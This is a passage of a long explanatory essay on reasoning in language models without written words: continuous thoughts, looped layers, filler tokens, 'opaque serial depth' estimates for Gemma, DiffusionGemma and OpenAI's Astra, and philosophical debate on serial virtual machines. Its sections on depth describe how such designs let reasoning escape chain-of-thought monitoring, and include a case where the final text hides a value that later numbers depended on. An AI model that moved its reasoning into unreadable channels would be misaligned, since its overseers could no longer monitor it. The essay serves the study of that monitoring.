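With three steps, both intermediate values appeared in the thoughts. With 4 to 31 steps, the lens usually found only the last one or two intermediate values. Giving the model from 1 to 20 thoughts, or from 2 to 7 layers, didn't produce a longer sequence.

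The model can sometimes answer without the early values because some steps destroy information. Suppose the last two numbers in the list are 10 and 5, and the running value before them is s. The next value is 10s + 1, then 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6. Since 50s is divisible by 50, the remainder after dividing by 50 is 6 whatever s was. Most multipliers destroy less information than these, but the losses add up over a long list, so a model can often do well by tracking only the last few steps.

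With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, multiplication never loses information, and the answer depends on the whole list. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the lens no longer showed even the last intermediate value. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a different task, where each step looks up the next state in a table. When every step was reversible, the trace of intermediate values disappeared on long sequences.

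The cup shuffles are also reversible. The architecture allows a model to solve the shuffle problems by applying one shuffle in each successive thought. Liang and Pan's small models didn't learn to do this, at least with CODI's training. No published test has yet traced a chain of more than a few dependent results through a large model's continuous thoughts.

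## Measuring how much serial computation happens between written words

Researchers use tests like Liang and Pan's to look for the dependent steps that a trained model takes. A model's design alone sets the maximum number of dependent steps it can take before it produces something a person can read, so a developer can work out that maximum before training the model.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) calls this number opaque serial depth. The researchers are interested in it for safety reasons, because AI companies read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and this works best when a model can't do long reasoning anywhere else.

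### A circuit with readable points

Counting layers is an ambiguous measure of serial computation because it isn't obvious what a layer is. Attention does more operations in sequence than a single multiplication does, and whether a rescaling step is a separate layer is a matter of taste. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the steps in a circuit, as in the theory of TC0. The wires in their circuits carry ordinary numbers, and each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number.

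The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a huge table listing the output for every possible input could replace any network.

A model that writes 500 tokens runs 500 times. To measure opaque serial depth, a researcher treats these runs as one large circuit, with each output wired to the inputs of the later runs, and marks the points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that passes through no other readable point. A standard transformer that reasons in words has the depth of a single pass, however much it writes, because a token separates each pass from the next.

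Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so the researchers calculate an upper bound on that circuit's depth from the operations the network performs as built.

1. Start at a readable point, such as an output token, and work backwards.
2. At each operation, take the largest depth among its inputs and add the operation's own depth.
3. Stop at the next readable points, which have a depth of zero.
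4. Do this for every readable point and keep the largest result.

An operation on one or two numbers has a depth of 1. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, as the thousand people did in ten rounds.

The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

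| Stage | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four products (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The true depth of this network is 1. The network computes a function of one number whose graph consists of straight segments, and the definition allows a single gate to compute any function of one number that is built from smooth pieces. A language model takes in thousands of numbers and won't reduce to a single gate this way, but its true depth may also be well below the calculated bound.

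### The Gemma 3 figures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can handle.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text. If the text has T tokens, each of these has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T. The stages before and after the layers add 48, so the total is

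22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

For the maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, which gives 4,490.

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth. Adding 300 filler dots to a 1,000-token prompt raises the bound from 4,450 to 4,458. The theorems about blank tokens lead us to expect this, since dots add width.

Most of the depth of 4,490 comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so it isn't a count of reasoning steps. For example, each hidden state in this model has 1,152 numbers, so a single weighted sum of them takes one round of multiplication and 11 rounds of addition, and a layer does several such sums in a row.

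The researchers also wrote a program that calculates the bound automatically. Its figures are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some shortcuts. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but their example had 28 layers instead of Gemma's 48, and they calculated its depth for 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

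The same program gave the opposite result for the newer Gemma 4 family. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter model. The number of parameters a model uses per token is therefore a poor guide to its depth.

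### How depth grows in different designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how the bound grows as models get larger. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of a hidden state, T the number of tokens and K the number of continuous thoughts.

| Design | The bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
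| Continuous thoughts | K × L × (log T + log D) |

A recurrent network carries a running memory from each token to the next. An unread path can go up through the layers and also along the row, so the row's length adds to the depth. With continuous thoughts, every thought adds a full pass. For a model like Gemma 3 1B, the bound would be about 4.5 million after 1,000 continuous thoughts, but it would stay at 4,490 after 1,000 written words. If a model also had an unreadable memory that lasted between conversations, there would be no bound in terms of L, T and D.

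These growth rates can also overstate the depth. Mamba, a recurrent design, usually updates its memory one token at a time, but a circuit can compute the same result in far fewer rounds, much as the workers combined the cup shuffles. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Nobody knows of a general shortcut of this kind for continuous thoughts.

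### DiffusionGemma and the choice of readable points

The definition lets the researcher decide which points are readable. Much can depend on this decision, as with DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google released in 2026. It writes a whole block of text at once and revises it repeatedly.

The block has 256 positions, which start with random tokens. In each round, the network reads the whole block and predicts a token for every position. It keeps the predictions it is fairly sure of and replaces the others with new random tokens. For each position, it also passes to the next round an average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, much like the mixtures in LT-Tuning.

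People can read the tokens that pass between rounds, but they can't directly read the lists. If the lists count as unreadable, a path can run through all 48 rounds, and the bound on depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If the lists count as readable, the path stops after each round, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's depth. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make its depth about a third as large.

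Engels and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, argue for the smaller figure. When they kept only the candidates with a probability above 3% in each list, the model did as well as before on tests of maths, coding and science. In answers to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of these candidates matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the finished text, even in the first rounds. Most of the information in the lists therefore seems to be guesses about the wording.

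Even when a model's intermediate states are readable, the final text may not show its reasoning. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it. An ordinary model can't change a word it has already written. A reader of the finished text would not see the digit that the later numbers depended on.

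### A stricter standard for readable points

Sheffield and colleagues propose fixed rules so that two people examining the same design will usually give the same answer. They treat a point as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things.

- The model first learned to produce material that people understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The point still produces only tokens whose meaning comes from that early training, apart from a few markers with a meaning that people have assigned, such as "end of text".
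- Developers haven't modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They add, as a safeguard, that training must not trace errors back through the point and adjust the parameters accordingly.

Continuous thoughts fail the test because they are lists of numbers, not tokens, and because training traces errors back through them. A thought fails even if the logit lens decodes it as 740. The invented symbols in *Thinking Without Words* fail because they had no meaning before the model learned to use them. They are discrete tokens that each carry little information, so a rule based only on how much information passes through a point would accept them. Sheffield and colleagues considered such a rule but didn't adopt it, because reasoning in invented symbols could be hard to monitor. A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary words, but it also has a hidden channel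 beside them, which creates an unread path that lengthens with every token.

The two groups disagree about feeding back a weighted mixture of likely next words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this should count as readable, because the mixture consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. They also cite Wu and colleagues' finding that a model given a mixture follows only a few lines of reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count it as unreadable, because the model's early training never included sums of several embeddings as input. They also count DiffusionGemma as deep, and they doubt that methods like Engels's will keep working as models get larger.

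Their rules can also count tokens as readable when nobody understands the reasoning. This happens if a model's written reasoning turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning, or if a model teaches itself to record the order of the cups in dots and commas. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to apply the rules before training begins. They recommend measuring the legibility of the reasoning separately.

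The new version also counts depth differently. One gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so multiplying two inputs by weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes one step instead of three. This rule and a few other reductions lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without the rules used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

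### Depth in open models and in OpenAI's

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed figure. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the length of the hidden states adds only 4 to the depth of each layer.

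Open models have become only slightly deeper in recent years. Their depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, so a model with 16 times as many is about twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing as they have, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, which would double it every three or four years. No open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had a depth of more than twice that.

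Two recent open models don't fit the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their measure. They are somewhat more concerned about Kimi K3, whose layers carry a running memory along the text.

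The company has given only a relative figure. Pachocki wrote on X in early September 2026, a few hours after The Information's report about Astra, that OpenAI's current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces his statement. He said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and added that monitoring written reasoning was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

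The report had alarmed safety researchers. Before Pachocki's reply, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*). Others worried less about Astra than about competitors adopting looping and taking it further. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

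The factor of two is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. At the rate open models have been getting deeper, depth would take three or four years to double.

Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the statement would also be true if OpenAI could adjust the number of loops in Astra and were currently keeping it low. A company can't easily add layers to a finished model, but it might be able to run a looped model for more loops after a little extra training. Redwood Research, where Sheffield's paper originated, wants companies to regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

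### Permitted depth and used depth

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much serial computation a model can do between written words. A trained model may use much less. Liang and Pan's small models usually tracked only one or two intermediate values, even with 20 continuous thoughts, and Ouro's maths score stayed the same when a memory-saving change lengthened its path of computation between written words.

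Adding depth to a trained model also does little by itself. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* (2026) describes a small firm's attempt to run a few middle layers of Qwen3.8-27B two or three times without retraining it. No setting improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than chance variation. For example, running layers 32 to 35 twice lowered the score by 0.15 points, while repeating the test on the unchanged model lowered it by 0.06. The test was informal, and knowledge questions may not need more steps.

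Models that learn how often to loop don't always loop as much as they can. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German experiment with a 12-layer model in which every layer could repeat up to three, five or seven times. The early layers learned to repeat very little, while the later ones repeated more. With up to three loops, the model did 6.4% better on maths than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Both models could run at most about 36 layers in sequence, so maximum depth alone didn't determine how well they did.

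However, a modest increase in depth may matter a lot if a model uses it well. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning, where a task's length is the time it takes people. Twice as many layers would then allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and the post predicts that extra loops will add less than extra layers.

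The post also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, who says experts on circuit complexity have so far told him that a limit on depth must be very low to guarantee much. If they are right, a depth figure within a factor of two of GPT-4's is little help in predicting which problems Astra can solve in one pass. Finding that out requires tests that suppress written reasoning, and even a large improvement on those tests could come from better use of the same depth.

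## Whether a serial virtual machine has to use language

A model with enough depth could do a long calculation between written words, but that calculation wouldn't necessarily be a serial machine like the one Dennett describes. Every network multiplies and adds numbers in some order. To find a virtual machine in that arithmetic, we have to be able to describe it in terms of states and rules, as a programmer does with the emulated Game Boy. If we can describe a wordless method this way, a serial virtual machine doesn't have to use words. It might still need something language-like, a term people use in several senses.

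### What makes a virtual machine real

Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, argues that virtual machines have causal powers even when physical events in the machine beneath them are enough to bring about the next ones. On this view, the emulated console is more than a convenient way of talking, even though the laptop's electronics account for everything the laptop does. His examples include compilers, editors and operating systems. Suppose a text editor underlines a word because its dictionary lacks it. If someone adds the word, the line disappears, and this explanation holds whatever chip the editor runs on.

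Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, treats the relation between mind and body as one case of the general problem of how a virtual machine can run on another machine, virtual or physical. Sloman and Chrisley, in *Virtual machines and consciousness*, propose to clarify the idea of consciousness by building virtual machines that have some of its features.

It is harder to say when a physical system really runs a given machine. Early accounts required only that each state of the system stand for a state of the machine and that their changes match, which is too easy to satisfy. If a mug of tea cools from 90 degrees to 80 and then 70, anyone can decide afterwards that these temperatures stand for the first three rows in the cup-shuffling problem. This mapping fits what happened, but we can't use it to work out what the tea would have done with a different shuffle.

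Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore also require the mapping to hold when someone interferes with the system. Let L be the physical system and H the simpler machine it may be running. A researcher makes a change i to L, and ω(i) is the matching change to H. If τ translates states of L into states of H, then L runs H when

τ(result of L after change i) = result of H after change ω(i)

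for every change that the mapping covers.

Their small example is a circuit that reads four bits. Its first intermediate value is 1 if the first two bits match, its second is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if the two intermediate values are equal. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the intermediate values are 0 and 1, so the output is 0. Geiger and colleagues also describe a neural network with two hidden layers in which a pair of units represents the first intermediate value. One unit computes the first bit minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero, so the two units are equal exactly when the bits match.

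For this input the pair holds 1 and 0. Suppose a researcher overwrites it with 0 and 0, as if the first two bits had matched. The circuit's first value and output would then both be 1, and the network's output also changes to 1. The transplants of stored states at filler dots were experiments of this type.

The same circuit can pass such tests for more than one machine. Geiger and colleagues show that a researcher can divide the circuit into different variables, so that the second intermediate value is already the final answer and the output only copies it. Each description predicts the effects of its own set of changes. The mappings need some further limit, and they think researchers should look for it in how well a description predicts and generalises.

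This suggests a practical test for a language model. Someone must be able to describe the machine's states and rules without describing the network, clearly enough that a person could follow them with pencil and paper. The rules must predict what the model does on new problems. If a researcher changes a state, the model must continue from the changed state as the rules require.

Whether a machine is serial depends on the level of description. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, criticises the common argument that brains can't be digital computers because computers are serial and brains are parallel. An ordinary digital computer is massively parallel at the level of its circuits, which is the level to compare with neurons.

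### Which wordless methods add a machine

Filler dots don't add a serial virtual machine. The step from one dot to the next doesn't depend on what the model has worked out, so the dots only give the network more room for its ordinary computation.

A looped transformer has a state and a rule by design, but it fails the test if the only way to state the rule is to list the block's parameters. The hand-built looped network that runs SUBLEQ programs passes because a person can run the same program on paper, and changing the network's program counter changes which line runs next.

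The Ouro and Huginn papers report no experiments that changed the models' hidden states to test a rule stated in advance. For these models, the evidence supports only the claim that looping does more of the network's own computation in sequence.

Invented symbols are a better candidate. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model that sees only two tokens at a time can simulate any finite automaton. The model's vocabulary consists of the automaton's states and inputs. For example, a turnstile has the states "locked" and "unlocked" and the inputs "coin" and "push". Given "locked" and "coin", the model writes "unlocked". The user then adds "push", and the model writes "locked". Any four symbols could replace these words, as long as the model has learned what follows each pair.

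The proof concerns what such a model could do. In *Thinking Without Words*, the question and the string of symbols together determine the model's probabilities for the next symbol, so the string serves as a state. Nobody has stated a rule governing the string that doesn't refer to the network. A researcher could look for one by changing a single symbol and seeing how this affects the later symbols and the answer.

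The graph search in *Reasoning by Superposition* is at least one clear case of a serial virtual machine that uses continuous thoughts. The state is the set of nodes reached so far, and the rule is to add every node one link away. A person could follow this rule with a coloured pencil and a map of the graph, so the network in the proof qualifies. The evidence for the trained version consists mainly of attention scores, which are weaker evidence than an intervention, and nobody has identified a rule that continuous thoughts follow in larger models.

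### Three meanings of "linguistic"

Three properties often go together in human inner speech.

- The steps are in a natural language such as English.
- The steps have a language-like format, made of discrete symbols that can recombine. The same parts make "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".
- The machine learned its steps from human language.

They come apart in machines.

| System | Steps in natural language | Discrete symbols that recombine | Learned from human language |
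|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | yes | yes | yes |
| Emulated Game Boy | no | yes | no |
| Hand-built looped network | no | yes | no |
| Invented symbols | no | discrete, but recombination is unproven | yes |
| Loops in Ouro and Huginn | no | not by design | yes |
| Continuous thoughts in Coconut | no | not by design | yes |

Filler dots don't fit the middle column well. They are discrete tokens, but the tokens themselves hold nothing that could recombine.

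Piccinini sets a stricter standard for a language-like format. It needs parts that act as subjects and predicates, a way to combine them into simple sentences, and a way to build complex sentences out of simple ones. An instruction such as SUBLEQ(A, B, 3) meets this standard loosely at best. It combines an operation with addresses, and the same addresses can appear in other instructions, but it is a command rather than an assertion.

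### Steps in natural language

If "language" means natural language, the steps of a serial virtual machine don't have to be in language. Neither the emulated console nor the SUBLEQ network takes its instructions in English.

A serial virtual machine can use English. Language agents are programs built around a language model that keep their plans and observations as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that they satisfy the hypothesis that thinking takes place in a language, and that their language of thought is English.

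Darwin wrote that a long train of thought needs words, just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra, and Dennett endorses the remark. Since figures and algebra aren't words, the comparison supports a need for some kind of notation at least as well as a need for speech.

Clark's view that words are a new resource, not a new style of processing, fits a transformer that writes out its reasoning, because it runs the same layers on its own words as on anyone else's. Dennett's description can also be true of it, because the network and its growing text together run a new machine whose state is the text, even though the network's way of computing stays the same. The text could be replaced by any record the network can read back, including one in invented symbols.

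According to Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, Peter Carruthers holds that natural language is what lets people combine representations from different domains. The sentence "the toy is to the left of the blue wall", for example, joins a direction with a colour. If the specialised parts of a mind have no other common format, a sentence could provide one. A transformer has less need of a sentence for this, because all its layers read and write the same kind of hidden state, whatever the subject. DeepSeek V3, for example, combined facts about two elements with only dots between the question and the answer.

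Rothschild thinks that language makes some kinds of inference much easier but isn't strictly necessary for them. He says his view is compatible with the claim by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues that language isn't necessary for any form of thought researchers have tested.

### Discrete symbols

Discrete symbols stop errors from building up. Suppose a hidden state stores a whole number, each step doubles it, and the network adds an error of 0.001 every time. The doubling also enlarges the earlier errors, so after ten steps the total is

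0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1.023

This is enough to turn one whole number into the next. If the network rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, the error never gets past 0.001. Choosing a token does this kind of rounding, whether the token is a word or a nonsense syllable.

Not every serial process needs this. The method for finding square roots shrinks errors as it goes, but it does so by losing information about its starting point. A machine that tracks the cups can't lose this information, because it has to keep all 120 orders distinct after every shuffle. To remove errors, it has to pull slightly wrong states back towards the right one without merging the 120 groups of states. Each group then works as a discrete symbol, whatever list of numbers encodes it.

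The SUBLEQ network and the graph-search construction both include a cleaning step of this kind. Chains of six continuous thoughts may be too short to need one. Growing errors could also explain why the full-bandwidth transformer was unstable in longer runs until the researchers changed its training.

Discrete symbols are also easy to reuse, since any later step can work on a result such as 740 once it is in a standard form. This works because the step that produces a result and the steps that use it share a format. LT-Tuning mixes hidden states with word embeddings to try to provide such a format without writing a word, and a looped block can learn to use its own output.

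#### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known case for a language-like format in *The Language of Thought* (1975). As Piccinini describes this view, people need an inner language, distinct from any spoken one, to learn and understand their first spoken language, and it resembles the formal languages of logic and computer science. Its symbols are digital, and the system that processes them is much like an ordinary computer. This more or less commits Fodor to the view that the inner language is innate, because children aren't exposed to any such code that they could learn.

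If Fodor is right, people could have a machine that works on symbols before they know any words, and culture wouldn't need to install it. His view therefore supports the claim that the machine needs a language-like format, but counts against the other two meanings.

Piccinini argues that the evidence about neurons rules out Fodor's version. In his view, some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, but they encode information non-digitally, and ordinary neural processes work on them. The hidden states of a trained looped model may be similar. The logit lens can often decode "Hungary" or 79 from a hidden state, though no part of the network has to store a separate symbol for either.

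Rothschild argues that language models are also evidence against Fodor, because they learned to reason in natural language without first having an inner language, which Fodor thought was impossible. This argument works against the claim that a learner must start with an inner language, but it doesn't rule out that training produces something like one inside the network. Rothschild adds that even recent defenders of Fodor's hypothesis argue for several smaller inner languages rather than one general one.

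#### Klein on the formats of transformers

The opposite worry is that transformers can't support a language-like format at all. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, sorts formats by how much structure they have. A set has no order, a list has a linear order, and a tree or graph allows richer connections. He thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs the richest kind, and argues that simple transformers support at most lists.

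Klein's argument starts from the fact that, apart from the rule that no position can read later ones, every operation in a transformer either treats each hidden state separately or compares all of them in the same way, so the architecture gives no pair of positions a special relationship. That rule adds an order, but it also means that a later word can't change what the network has computed for an earlier one. Klein's example is "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". The word "fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but the network's states at "To fish" are the same in both. To build the right grammatical tree, a later position would have to hold the whole structure so far. Klein doubts that transformers do this, though he admits that his argument isn't decisive.

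Some of the wordless methods count against the limit. The graph-search network stores each link at its own marker in the row and follows links from one thought to the next, and a graph is one of Klein's examples of a richer format. This doesn't directly contradict Klein's argument, which covers only simple models that predict the next token. Loops alone wouldn't help with "To fish", because an earlier position can't use information from a later one, however many rounds the model runs. The whole sentence is available to thoughts or written words that come after it, so a model could work out the correct reading there.

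Klein's positive proposal is more relevant to serial machines. He suggests that a transformer computes the states that some automaton would pass through while reading the text, often by a parallel shortcut. His simplest case is an automaton that goes into state A whenever it reads a 0 and state B whenever it reads a 1. A network can find every state at once by replacing each 0 with A and each 1 with B, however long the string is.

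A shortcut network can give all the right states without running the serial machine, and an intervention can reveal this. For example, an automaton can record whether it has read an odd number of 1s so far. If a researcher flips its state after the fifth symbol, every later state flips too. A shortcut network calculates each position's state from the string itself, so the same change at the fifth position might affect nothing later.

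If Klein is right, language models also show that a system can write fluent English while its internal format is simpler than a grammar. Conversely, a system can have a language-like format without using a language, since the Game Boy has discrete symbols that recombine but no English.

A long, exact chain of steps that keeps all the earlier information needs states that stay discrete, though vectors can hold them. Parts that can be recombined help a machine reuse its results and run more than one program, but a turnstile works without them. None of these arguments requires the machine to use subjects and predicates, as a language does.

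### Learning from human language

People wrote the Game Boy's program and set the SUBLEQ network's parameters by hand, so a serial virtual machine doesn't have to learn anything from human language. The small looped networks in the Ouro paper that learned arithmetic modulo 23 may be a trained example, although people designed the notation used for their input.

Rothschild argues that, among AI systems, only those trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. Systems that play Go or recognise faces excel at one task, and in 2024 no system trained only on video could continue a video in a way that showed a good grasp of causation and human behaviour.

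His explanation is that language compresses information. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft at video-call quality takes about 12 million. The video also shows what the thief looked like and how they broke the lock, but someone who only needs to know that the bicycle is gone has to pick that fact out of the rest. Text already leaves out most of the irrelevant detail. Chess notation is compact too, but it can describe only chess, whereas a language can describe nearly anything.

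This explanation applies mostly to what a model learns from, and less to the format it later reasons in. Coconut, CODI, the invented symbols and Pfau's dots all relied on written solutions in training. DeepSeek V3, which benefited from dots without special training, had already learned from a vast amount of text. In each case, human notation helped divide problems into steps before the wordless method took over that task.

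Research on how children learn numbers suggests the same is true of people, according to Rothschild. People seem to grasp the idea of a greater number, and exact numbers up to three, without language, but they seem to need a system of symbols for counting to understand exactly four or five. A counting system can be spoken or written in figures, so the research is better evidence that people need learned symbols than that they need sentences.

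Learning from language therefore isn't necessary for a serial virtual machine, but so far every system with a general one has learned from language. In a 2026 note added to his chapter, which he wrote in 2024, Rothschild says that newer reasoning models support his conclusions. He says that world models, which learn to predict how scenes develop, would call for discussion but probably wouldn't change the basic argument. He also says what would prove him wrong, such as a game-playing system with no training on language that learns new video games as quickly as people do.

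## How much of Dennett's analogy applies to wordless reasoning

A written chain of thought has, at least on the surface, all five features of Dennett's Joycean machine. The wordless methods keep only some of them.

| Feature | Filler tokens | Looped layers | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | no | yes | possible, but seldom shown |
| Serial machine on parallel hardware not made for it | no serial machine | partly, because the loop is built in | yes |
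| Learned from culture | yes, through written text | depends on the training data | yes, in the main methods so far |
| Words addressed to oneself | no | no | no words, but perhaps a message |
| Narrow channel, widely available content | reaches only higher layers | very wide channel, reaches all repeated layers | wider than a word, reaches every layer |

### Order and hardware

Filler tokens don't have the first feature, because they add no serial steps. Looped layers have it by design. Continuous thoughts allow it, but Liang and Pan's small models tracked only the last one or two values of a long calculation.

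Every transformer is parallel, so the second feature depends on where the serial order comes from. For Dennett it is a habit that training installs in the brain, and he expected an anatomist to find no sign of it. In Ouro the serial order is visible in the code, which runs the same block four times. Coconut is closer to Dennett's picture, because Hao's team started from GPT-2, which has no special parts for serial thought, and trained it to use its own hidden states as inputs. An engineer had to write the program that feeds those states back, but a written chain of thought needs such a program too, and a person talking aloud needs air to carry the sound from mouth to ear.

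Dennett also thinks his machine needs the right sort of low-level noise in its hardware to produce the right kinds of variation, and the Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of his essay collection, supports this view. A written chain varies because the program draws its tokens at random. Coconut feeds back its hidden state unchanged, so the same question produces the same thoughts every time. Huginn's random starting point has little effect on the path its loop takes. The model that Zou and colleagues trained to sample its thoughts is closer to what Dennett describes.

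### What the wordless methods owe to written language

Dennett supposes that people first talked to themselves aloud and later learned to do it silently. Coconut's training follows the same order, replacing written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts in stages, so those thoughts derive partly from language even when no words remain.

Small looped networks learned arithmetic modulo 23 without written steps, but Ouro and Huginn learned from enormous amounts of text. So whether a looped model has the third feature depends on its training data.

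Reading is a good example of culture installing new machinery in the human brain. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter from a book on intelligence, describes an area near the underside of the left temporal lobe that, in people who can read, learns to turn visual input into text. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and few people could read until a few generations ago, so the chapter concludes that an ordinary piece of cortex with the right connections learned the job. Innate design and culture are harder to separate in a language model, because a single training process on human text takes the place of both evolution and schooling.

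### Messages and stored states

In Dennett's story, talking to oneself works because the speaker processes the question they hear as if somebody else had asked it. We could therefore count a signal as a message to oneself if the receiver processes it like a signal from outside, and as only a stored state otherwise.

A model's own words count as messages by this test because the network reads them with the same layers it uses for the user's words. The state that a looped block passes to its next round is a stored state, because it never leaves the network and no user could supply one. A filler dot enters the network the same way a word does, but it has no content.

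A continuous thought is harder to classify. It is a vector that enters at the first layer, as words do, but nobody else sends the model such vectors. LT-Tuning makes the vector more like a message by mixing in ordinary word embeddings.

Another test is whether different parts of the system can read the signal. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) describes a formal model of a mind in which many processors share an inner language called Brainish, which is much richer than English and expresses inner speech, vision and sensations. Each processor also has a private language for its own work. In this model, an inner message can be wordless as long as it is in the shared language.

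By that standard, a continuous thought is a message if the model can use it for different tasks. A researcher could take a thought that holds "Hungary" and check whether the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency and language. The swapping experiments on continuous thoughts tested whether the answer changed, but not whether one thought could be used for several tasks. Researchers at Anthropic have run this kind of test on the hidden states of ordinary language models.

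### Unspoken words inside a forward pass

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a hidden state that a model could put into words if asked. They compared these parts with the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared space that all of them can read.

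The logit lens treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were already in the top layer's format, which works badly low in the network. The Jacobian lens translates the state first. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to a hidden state would change the top-layer states at the same position and at all later ones. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J_ℓ. The readout is then

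scores = U · norm( J_ℓ h(ℓ, t) )

If J_ℓ left the state unchanged, this would be the logit lens. A state can make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts leaves the state's general tendency to make the model say the word, now or later.

The lens gives every token its own direction in the hidden states. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

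In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component with an equally strong rugby component and changed nothing else, the model named rugby. In Ismael's terms, this content is a chart rather than smoke, because changing it changes what the system does.

Swaps also work on steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with such a step, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time.

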